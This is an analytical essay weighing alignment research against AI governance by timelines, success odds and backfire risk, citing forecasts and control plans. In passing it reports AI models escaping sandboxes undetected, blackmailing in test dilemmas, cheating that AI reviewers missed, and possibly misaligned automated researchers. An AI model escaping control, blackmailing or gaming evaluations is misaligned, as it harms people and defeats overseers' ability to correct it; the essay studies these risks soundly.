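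- a fix that one company can make to its own models, taking six months
- a law that takes a year to pass and then, like most of the SAFE AI Act, another 18 months to start, so 2.5 years in all
- an ambitious research programme that takes five years, as RLHF did.

The fix arrives in time in 84% of cases, the law in 42% and the research programme in 18%. The table also includes medians of one year and 24 years, the latter roughly matching the expert panel's 2050.

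| Lead time | Median of 1 year | Median of 2 years | Median of 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 84% | 99% |
| 2.5 years | 18% | 42% | 93% |
| 5 years | 3% | 18% | 87% |

Short timelines hurt slow work, whether or not the work is technical. The long research programme does worse than the law in every column, and a voluntary agreement that takes six months would do as well as the quick technical fix. Someone who abandons legislation because AI is coming soon should also be reluctant to start a five-year research programme, unless they have reason to think it can go faster.

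These percentages are only the chances of arriving in time, and the work must also succeed. Suppose the research programme has a 50% chance of producing a method that companies adopt, and the law has a 20% chance of passing and being enforced. Multiplying each by its chance of arriving in time gives about 9% for the research and 8% for the law. These inputs are also invented, but they show how accounting for the deadline can almost eliminate a large advantage in the odds of success.

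The yearly chance probably rises over time rather than staying constant, because most forecasters expect AI research to accelerate. If it rose in proportion to time, with the median still at two years, the six-month fix would have a 96% chance of arriving in time, the law 34% and the five-year programme about 1%. Compared with a constant chance, acceleration therefore improves the odds that quick work finishes in time and reduces them for slow work.

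Uncertainty about the median strengthens the case for slow work. Someone who gives equal weight to the one-year and 24-year columns should give the five-year programme about a 45% chance of arriving in time, because it very likely would if the long forecasts are right. Work that is hopeless on the shortest timeline can therefore still be worth doing for someone who takes the other forecasts seriously.

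Some policies would also delay the deadline. If a one-year halt began before superhuman AI arrived, there would be only four years of the five-year programme in which that AI could arrive, which raises the programme's chance of finishing first from 18% to 25%. A technical method cannot usually give other work more time.

### Can AI speed up alignment research?

Defenders of research can fairly reply that AI progress may shorten the five-year programme without speeding up the legislature, because AI can do research but cannot vote. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work, was the plan behind OpenAI's Superalignment team, and ARC and Anthropic now have versions of it.

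METR's finding gives the reply some numbers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress means that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing as usual, the algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 times.
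2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time. If both matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes about four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at about ten times and calls the figure very uncertain.

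Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close. We can run the same formula backwards for alignment. If AI multiplies the labour of alignment researchers by ten but they get no extra computing power, their output rises by √10, or about 3.2 times. Suppose the five-year programme needs four years to find a result and one year to confirm it and get companies to adopt it. Finding the result three times as fast cuts the total to about 2.3 years and raises the chance of arriving in time from 18% to 45%, slightly higher than the law's chance. Even if AI found the result instantly, the remaining year would limit the chance to 71%.

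AI could therefore cancel the disadvantage of short timelines if it speeds up alignment research as it apparently has Anthropic's other research, but there is little evidence that it does. The best result of 2026 is the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which a method found by AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on two small models. The agents sped up the search for a result, but the next part of the lead time is confirmation on a commercial model, and another of their methods showed no clear benefit on Claude Sonnet 4.

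That experiment suited AI agents because a computer could score every attempt, which lets an agent try hundreds of ideas overnight. Attempts at ARC's current target, estimating a network's average output, can be scored the same way. But nobody has a way to score answers to many other alignment questions, such as whether an argument about deceptive models is sound, or whether a safety method will still work on a system more capable than any that exists. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it is least informative about these questions.

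Checking may then become the slow step. People would have to do much of it, since AI reviewers often missed the cheating that Greenblatt described. An expert who has to read every AI-written paper closely, because some are persuasive but wrong, cannot read ten times as fast. If this added a year to confirmation in the example, the chance of arriving in time would fall from 45% to about 31%.

An AI researcher could itself be misaligned. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. The AI systems most able to help with alignment will also appear last, perhaps only months before the deadline. Earlier, weaker systems are easier to trust but can do less.

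In October 2026, however, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published in late November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may differ in how much they have automated or in how they measure progress. Either way, an alignment team could have AI do most of its programming and still produce results at about the same rate as before.

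The claim that AI cannot speed up legislatures is mostly right. AI can draft a bill or summarise the comments on it in minutes, but drafting rarely holds bills up. The 11 AI bills still waiting for a vote of the full House in mid-September, for example, were already written. Disagreement and a crowded calendar take up most of the time. The same is true of the last step in research, getting a company to adopt a safety method. If the method makes a model slower or more expensive and the company does not want to pay for that, using AI to propose it sooner does not shorten the argument inside the company.

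### Acting after a shock

Advocates of governance reply that laws are slow only in normal times. After a shock, governments can act in weeks. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared the coronavirus a national emergency. In March 2023, ten days after a data leak at OpenAI, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month.

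The Italian case was quick because the law and the regulator already existed. Existing law also helped, on a smaller scale, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office, as the legal research organisation LawAI describes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, while California's narrower definition of an incident did not cover it. Europe could get that report in 2026 because it had started work on the Act in 2021. LawAI assumes in another paper that building the institutions to govern transformative AI will take years, so governments cannot wait for the technology before they begin.

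The response to the Hugging Face incident does not suggest that moderate shocks are enough to get laws passed. Congress had passed no law in response by early December. In September, three state lawmakers who had led the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois sought a quick voluntary agreement rather than another statute. Their open letter, announced by Senator Scott Wiener's office, asked AI companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing development. It calls such coordination "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (New York State Assembly, 2026).

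Companies can act faster than governments when they choose to, which is also why a technical fix can take only months. But a shock strong enough to persuade all of them to act may do serious harm or come too late. A response within weeks also tends to use whatever measures are ready. A halt would need agreed limits and reliable inspections to check that companies kept to them, and nobody can design those inspections in two weeks.

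### What could pay off within a year

Jurkovic has tried to sort work by lead time. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 without a slowdown. He thinks that if the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI research is accelerating, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months. For people without technical skills, and plausibly for many with them, he considers three kinds of work by far the most promising:

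- **Lab advocacy**, meaning work to persuade AI companies to pause or pace themselves without government involvement.
- **Lobbying in California** for a law or an executive order that would have the same effect.
- **Lobbying the federal government**, if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face one happens within six months.

Jurkovic favours technical assessments that would make a pause workable by measuring AI progress, the automation of research and how companies divide their computing power. He also favours investigations inside companies that could establish how dangerous the models are, and he urges company staff to give outside investigators the access and time they need. He still wants some people to work on alignment itself, especially of the early automated researchers, and on getting companies to make greater sacrifices for safety, for instance by keeping their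 models' written reasoning readable.

Jurkovic does not sort work into technical and political. Much of the technical work he rates highest is meant to support a pause, and he thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are doing things that will not help in time either. He applies the lesson of the worked example with a median timeline of little more than a year. On that assumption, a conventional research programme and a conventional bill are both nearly useless.

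Lead time is also a problem for part of his own list. A new California bill on SB 53's calendar would become law in September 2027 and take effect in January 2028, about 13 months from now and just outside his window. An executive order would be quicker, and persuading companies could be quicker still. But competing companies would have to pause together, and the accord suggests they can agree on much less than that in a few months.

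The list also depends heavily on his forecast, which has moved by two years in each direction since he first published it. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback should the crucial events come later. Assessments of AI progress pass both tests, because they would be useful to a company deciding whether to pause next summer and to a regulator in 2035. A campaign for an immediate pause has more to lose if nothing dramatic has happened by 2028, because people would be less likely to believe its next warnings.

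## How likely is technical alignment to succeed in time?

For technical alignment to succeed in time, researchers must find a method before superhuman AI arrives, the method must work on that AI, and companies must use it. Very few people have published a probability that all three will happen. Most of the available estimates are of the risk of AI takeover or human extinction, and neither can be used as the probability that alignment research succeeds.

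A 20% estimate of takeover risk does not imply an 80% chance that technical alignment succeeds. The 80% also includes futures in which governments halt development or today's methods turn out to be good enough. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* argues that people have a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. The 20% includes futures in which researchers find a working method but a company does not use it.

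### What the published figures measure

Some of the estimates below come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, and from the Transformer news article *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Neel Nanda's estimate appeared in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

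| Who | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction |
| David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 5–8% | AI causes human extinction, assuming no further progress on alignment |

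Dalrymple's figure is the most informative about research because it assumes that research stops. He seems to think that today's methods are probably enough to prevent extinction. MIRI considers almost the same case and gives no percentage, but writes that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

Survey estimates are lower. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Each respondent to the extinction question saw one of three versions. One was about AI advances in general, one added a limit of 100 years, and one was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is closest to a failure of alignment. The 1,321 answers to the general version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was raised by a minority of very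 high estimates.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a similar question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The question was worded slightly differently and asked two years later, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so estimates like this depend heavily on who answers.

### Christiano's figures for one year and three

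Paul Christiano, who heads ARC, helped invent RLHF and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, comes closer than most to estimating the odds that alignment research will succeed. Speaking as a private citizen in a November 2026 podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that he would put it significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows.

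If "significantly higher" means 15–20%, and a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence built that quickly would take over roughly 45–60% of the time.

News reports disagreed about the period Christiano's longer forecast covered. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), an account of his lectures in Toronto, reports that he called AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower because governments might step in. The opening of *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) implies that the coin flip covers only the next year or so. The same article gives a one-year figure of 20%, which includes not only takeover but also people whom "collateral damage" prevents from living normally. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover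 Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) correctly separates the one-year and three-year figures.

According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The chance that at least one approach works could still be above 50%. If five approaches each had a 30% chance and succeeded or failed independently, at least one would work 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If a shared weakness made them all succeed or fail together, the chance would stay at 30%. Christiano has worried that popular methods might all stop working at the same point, so he probably expects something between these two cases.

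Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another, but he fears that companies won't be able to slow down at that point. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano thinks the companies' security is so weak that a rival could steal their models or methods and race ahead during a slowdown. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he expects to take at least months, possibly 6 to 12.

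Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view because of the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems produced in about a month and METR's finding on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Both are evidence about how fast AI is advancing, so his estimate could rise even if alignment research has gone no worse, because researchers would have less time to finish it.

### Greenblatt's five plans

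Ryan Greenblatt's estimates address this more directly because they show how takeover risk changes with the time and effort available. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, including a Plan E that the title leaves out. Each assumes less political will than the one before.

| Plan | Who has the will to act | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years of heavy investment in safety and slow, controlled AI progress |
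| B | The US government | It secures a lead of 1–3 years for concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | It spends a lead of 2–9 months on misalignment, then quickly hands safety work to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | It uses limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | There is little dedicated work, so the priority is to build political will |

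Greenblatt puts takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. He gives 45% for Plan D, which is roughly today's level of effort. His later estimate for strong international cooperation was about 19%.

Every plan includes technical work, though E includes little. The gap between D and A is therefore an estimate of what time, money and enforcement would add to that work. It was originally 38 percentage points, and is 26 with the later figure. Greenblatt told Transformer that "risk is very elastic to how much people try".

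The estimated 30-point gap between E and D suggests that a small, serious technical team can achieve a lot. But that team needs a company willing to give it computing power, and OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team what it had promised. The figures also don't show how to divide the credit between research and governance. Success takes both research and time, since excellent researchers might not finish in two months, and ten years without any alignment research would leave the problem roughly where it started.

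Plan C also relies on the strong assumption that a responsible company is ahead. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a similar scenario, in which such a company leads and its managers would accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, explains that the company might wait until just before a rival catches up, because it could then do alignment research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence, the most capable help available. Theft, which concerns Christiano, could undermine this plan, because a company whose methods have been stolen may have no lead left.

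### What optimists are optimistic about

Jan Leike, who once co-led the Superalignment team and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is one of the more optimistic people in the field. Early in 2025 he was worried enough about models that cheat and deceive to write an internal memo. He explains in *Alignment is not solved* why the memo "didn't age well". In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than models from four months earlier, and Opus 4.5, two months later, was better still. Fairly simple changes to training accounted for much of the improvement.

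Leike gives no probability of success and says that aligning superhuman systems is an unsolved problem. He is optimistic because he sets an easier target, the automated researcher of roughly human ability that Superalignment set out to build. He argues that people can check such a model's work because alignment research is their own field, and that if people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, the model could too.

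However, Leike's team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which, like much alignment research, have no clear way to score the answers. Leike's partial answer is that researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas and could let AI systems work on those first.

A commenter on the essay raised the deeper problem that thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. The copies' questionable judgements would run throughout the work, from the design of the code to the choice of what to plot, so a large automated research effort could give people more confidence than it should. Leike's evidence also stops at Opus 4.5, so it does not include the Mythos 5 incidents.

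Others share his view of current models but draw different conclusions. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage, so he thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) also considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. They disagree mostly about whether alignment in current models will carry over to future ones, and better audit scores on current models cannot settle that.

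### An estimate built from its parts

Since the published figures do not give the chance that research succeeds, one way to estimate it is to multiply the chances of four things that have to happen:

*P*(success) = *P*(found) × *P*(transfers) × *P*(in time) × *P*(used)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The second, for example, is the chance that a method works on superhuman AI, given that researchers have found one that works on current models. The inputs here are assumptions chosen to show the method:

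- **Found:** 60%
- **Transfers:** 50%
- **In time:** 45%, the figure from the earlier worked example in which AI helps to shorten a five-year programme
- **Used:** 70%

The result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.7, or about 9%. Changing one input at a time gives the following.

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Found rises from 60% to 90% | 14% |
| Transfers rises from 50% to 80% | 15% |
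| Transfers falls from 50% to 5% | 1% |
| In time falls from 45% to 18%, because AI does not speed up the research | 4% |
| In time rises from 45% to 90% | 19% |
| Used rises from 70% to 95% | 13% |

Having more time raises the chance of success the most. In the earlier example, AI help cut the programme to about 2.3 years. If a two-year halt started today and researchers kept the same AI help, superhuman AI could arrive before they finished only in the programme's last few months, so their chance of finishing in time would be about 90%. Governance can also affect the last input. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told an interviewer in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. A law requiring companies to use a safety method could therefore make research more likely to succeed.

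The table also shows why pessimists and optimists reach such different estimates. Someone who agrees with MIRI about transfer gets 1% with the other inputs unchanged. Someone who thinks the four chances are 90%, 80%, 70% and 90% gets 45%.

### Why long chains can mislead

Such an estimate is often too low because success at one step can make success at the next more likely, as with ten generations of supervision. For example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, researchers will probably find a method, and that method will probably also transfer, arrive sooner and cost less to use.

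| Condition | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Transfers | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| In time | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Used | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 51% | 0.3% | 26% |

The averages for the four conditions are the same as before, but the chance of success is 26% instead of 9%. Multiplying the averages was a mistake. If researchers find a method, alignment is probably easy, so the chance that the method transfers should be 70% by this table, not 50%.

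Splitting a plan into more steps can also lower the estimate. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) sketches a four-step technical route that starts by getting AI systems to follow instructions in situations where they could not successfully go rogue. Giving each step an 80% chance would put the whole route at 41%. Dividing every step in two and giving each half 80% would lower that to 17%, although the plan is the same. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver multiplied six stages at 50% each to give Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win.

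A single chain also leaves out other ways to succeed, such as a second approach that works when the first one fails. The four conditions above leave out some ways to fail too, such as a rival stealing the leading company's models or automated researchers all making the same mistake.

### Are there comparable numbers for governance?

Published estimates for governance are scarcer, and most apply only if people agree to act. Irving told 80,000 Hours that slowing AI would be hard, but that agreement among fewer than 10 people would probably be enough. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Neither estimates how likely those people are to agree.

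*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This shows support for a slowdown, but most researchers do not decide what their companies do. Alexander recalls that until about 2023, people in AI safety thought a global pause had only a slim chance, and that they then decided the chance was better than they had expected. He gives no figure for either view.

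Greenblatt thinks people should concentrate mainly on Plans C and D, where staff and leaders at AI companies matter most. Since the risk is lowest under Plan A, which involves strong international cooperation, his advice suggests he considers such cooperation unlikely or hard to influence.

A global pause also has to meet four conditions. Governments have to agree to it, and the agreement has to cover every developer capable of building superhuman AI, start in time, and last until somebody finds a method that works. If each condition had an even chance, the pause would have about a 6% chance of succeeding. This estimate could be too low for the same reason as the one for research, because an incident frightening enough to make governments agree would probably also make them act faster and include more countries.

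### How much weight the numbers can bear

These estimates are unstable even when they come from one person. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and also that he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50%. Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Greenblatt's figure for strong international cooperation almost tripled. Revising an estimate in response to evidence is sensible, but changes this large suggest that the original figures were not precise.

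Surveying more experts would not settle the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them. The first explanation is a reason to trust the low survey median less, and the second is a reason to be more sceptical of high figures from safety researchers. Forecasters also have no past AI takeovers to check their predictions against.

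One forecaster's estimates are more useful for comparing plans than as absolute figures, because the same assumptions about AI lie behind each number. Greenblatt might be far too pessimistic about every plan and still be right that time and cooperation would greatly reduce the risk. That conclusion still held after he revised his estimates, since 19% is less than half of 45%. Comparing Christiano's odds for a technical approach with someone else's guess about a treaty is much less reliable, because the entire gap could come from differences between the forecasters.

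## Could either kind of work make things worse?

Work meant to reduce AI risk can also increase it, and the chance that it does is called backfire risk. The estimates of success so far leave this out, since failure in them means only wasted effort. Alignment research and governance advocacy both carry backfire risk, and the case with the longest record comes from alignment research.

### RLHF and the rush to invest

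RLHF, the alignment method that companies have adopted most widely, also helped them turn language models into products. Those products attract users and bring in money that pays for larger models. If more capable AI arrives sooner as a result, researchers have less time to work out how to align it.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, traces this history in *What just happened?*. In 2021 several OpenAI researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet, partly because they expected browsing to make it more honest. ChatGPT grew out of that project, and a researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving, who now wants a pause, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model. He then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF. Demis Hassabis,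 DeepMind's co-founder, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defended his work on the method from 2017 to 2020. He argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how far models had come, which something else would soon have made them notice. In the comments, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, out of a total of $200–500 billion. He thought an increase of 2–5% might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, but added that ChatGPT had other accelerating effects.

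Ngo disputes the claim about imitation. He cites the InstructGPT result, in which a small RLHF model beat a far larger one that he says had learned from good examples. But the larger model was the original GPT-3, so the result does not show what good examples alone could have done. Hassabis's remark and Microsoft's early Bing chatbot are better evidence for Ngo. According to Ngo, the chatbot did not use RLHF and gave "fairly unhinged" answers.

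Christiano's defence also weakens the best success story in alignment research. If RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT, it did little harm, but its inventors also deserve little credit for how well chatbots behave. If they made well-behaved chatbots available months earlier, they probably also brought the investment forward by months rather than two weeks.

Defenders can still say that another company would have built a popular chatbot anyway. Ngo answers that the other likely builders were also alignment researchers, who were using the same excuse. Each might have been right that stopping on their own would achieve little, but together they could have made a difference.

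Ngo expects this to happen again. Methods for judging work that people cannot easily check would help companies train more capable models as well as safer ones. An AI system that can do alignment research can probably do most other AI research too. He claims that the label "alignment research" no longer shows that a project makes the world safer, though he does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

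### Obedient models and bad users

Some alignment research makes models better at doing what their users want, including users who want to cause harm. Stephen Casper raises this concern in his 2025 essay on AI safety as a never-ending institutional struggle. He thinks malicious or reckless people are far more likely to cause a catastrophe than people following the best safety practices of their time. Reckless developers may not bother with better alignment methods, and malicious ones would get a more reliable tool.

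The UK AI Security Institute's sandbox experiment suggests how much a model's obedience can matter. If Claude Mythos 5.2 had never refused to attempt an escape, and had succeeded as often as it did when it tried, undetected escapes from the weakest sandbox would have risen from about 16% of runs to 45%.

The same training methods can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so alignment with a careful developer protects against bad users. But it offers no protection if the developer or its government has bad intentions, and anyone who can download a model can try to train the refusals away.

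One commenter on Casper's essay replied that leaving alignment unsolved would be worse, because more and more people would eventually be able to run powerful systems that do not care whether humans live or die, and running them would be profitable. Casper answered that people were, more likely than not, already good enough at alignment for safety. That view is hard to maintain after the Mythos 5 incidents.

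The objection applies to research that only makes models more useful to whoever is giving the orders, but much less to research on detecting deception, which is of little use to a criminal.

### False assurance

Safety work can also lead a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have held back. Suppose one new model in five has a serious hidden fault, and a test catches 80% of the faulty models and never fails a sound one. A model that passes has about a 5% chance of being faulty (0.04 / 0.84). If the developer then trains its models on examples that resemble the test, so that faulty ones pass 90% of the time, a model that passes has about an 18% chance of being faulty (0.18 / 0.98). A developer that has not noticed the change will still believe the chance is about 5%.

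Technical alignment work can create false assurance. Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a low blackmail rate after training on test-like dilemmas, but that low rate did not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's researchers found this with a broader set of tests and published the results, so research can also correct false assurance, but only if training has not distorted those results as well.

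Outside evaluators can create false assurance too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the way regulators oversee banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's October review was hardly reassuring, but METR had no power to stop Anthropic, which released Claude Mythos 5.2 a month later.

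### Lending talent and a good name

Alignment researchers who join an AI company give it skilled staff and make it look responsible. Ngo thinks Christiano's time at OpenAI had this effect. Christiano's predictions about AI were good, so people took them as support for OpenAI's whole strategy, and Ngo can find no public criticism of the company from those years. Ngo also criticizes himself. He took seriously Sam Altman's argument that faster progress would be safer because it would leave less unused computing power. He changed his mind only after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

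Others reply that AI companies would be more dangerous without alignment researchers. Greenblatt, for example, estimates that even a small, serious technical team would greatly reduce takeover risk. Alignment work can both speed a company up and make it safer, and which effect is larger probably depends on the job. Investigating a company's misbehaving models does little to speed it up, while making its chatbot more helpful may speed it up a lot.

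### How advocacy can backfire

Governance advocacy can provoke opposition from people who would otherwise have paid little attention. Companies that dislike a patchwork of state laws can ask Congress to pre-empt them with a national rule, which may require much less. In *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), a Hoover Institution podcast episode, the economist Patrick McLaughlin calls the patchwork a "50-state tollbooth problem" and compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany.

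This danger is real, but it has done limited damage so far. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California's SB 53 still took effect the next month, other states have followed, and the main bills now in Congress would not override stronger state rules.

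Warnings about AI can also make it more attractive. Critics of the safety movement argue that a government which believes superintelligence is possible and supremely powerful will want to build it for its military. The warnings may have strengthened the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate, though they did not create the commercial interest in AI.

Advocates can also win the wrong rules. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), an essay by a chartered engineer, argues that rules based on speculative harms can write mistaken assumptions into law, protect established companies and prevent the experiments that would reveal the real risks. The essay recommends that governments instead build the technical capacity to spot harm early and react quickly. That is good advice for harms that start small, but much weaker for a system that could take control,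 because even a quick reaction might come too late.

The investment firm a16z makes a similar argument, that AI's future is too uncertain for comprehensive regulation. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this uncertainty is a reason to avoid rules for particular uses of AI, which are the kind a16z prefers.

Some people go further and suspect that the companies warn about extinction to get rules that shut out their competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects this, partly because independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. This is a good answer to the accusation about motives, but a law can protect large companies even if nobody intended it to. OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 is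 mildly reassuring on this point, because the company probably would not have opposed a law that favored it.

### Unused computing power after a pause

If a pause stopped the training of new models but chips kept improving, developers could resume with much more computing power than they had when they stopped. If the computing power a given sum buys doubled every two years, a developer could spend the same amount of money as before and train with four times as much computing power after a four-year pause. It would skip the intermediate models, whose small failures people could have learned from.

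A "hardwired pause" is meant to prevent a growing stock of training chips that could be misused. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, describes the proposal, from a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Over time, governments would also phase out most or all of the old chips. The group concludes that a pause of at least ten years is feasible, but it assumes that world leaders would want one if they could trust others to keep to it.

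Others have the opposite worry, that AI development would never recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives much of current progress, and that a pause would probably scare investors away and be hard to reverse. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Either sudden progress or no progress could follow a pause, but an opponent who treats both as likely is assuming that the same pause would be both too easy and too hard to end.

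Somebody would also have to decide when to restart. *Alignment to Evil* points out that governments would probably set the terms, so authoritarians could capture whatever project used the time to solve alignment. If the project succeeded, they would have a superintelligence that obeyed them, which is Casper's worry about misuse on the largest scale.

### Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness

The most disputed way for advocacy to backfire is to slow down careful developers while others carry on. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for a group of ideas that had become popular among people worried about AI:

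- A company that takes alignment seriously must stop building more capable AI, even if it expects its competitors to continue.
- Its employees who take alignment seriously should quit, including those who work on alignment.
- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries do not.

Alexander groups the alternatives into Plan A, which aims for a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. (Greenblatt's plans with the same letters are narrower.) *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it probably will not happen, so many of the futures in which people survive are ones in which careful companies stayed in the lead and used it well. On this argument, SURA gives up the chance of such a future to make a pause more likely, and Alexander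 thinks it does not make a pause more likely.

A simple formula shows what this depends on. If *p* is the chance of a global pause, then:

total risk = *p* × (risk with a pause) + (1 − *p*) × (risk without one)

Greenblatt puts the risk at 19% with strong international cooperation and 45% with roughly today's effort. If a pause counts as strong cooperation and has a 10% chance of happening, the total risk is 42.4%. A campaign that raises the chance of a pause to 15% lowers the total to 41.1%. But if the campaign also raises the risk without a pause by more than about 1.5 percentage points, it does more harm than good. On Greenblatt's numbers, a small, serious safety team lowers the risk by 30 points, so losing a twentieth of that reduction would be enough to cancel the campaign's gain.

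This supports Alexander on one part of SURA, the advice that alignment staff should quit. But if someone thinks the risk without a pause is 90%, the campaign could raise that risk by about 4 points before it did net harm, and the departing researchers would probably have achieved little by staying. If the people who quit were making models more capable, their departure might reduce the risk.

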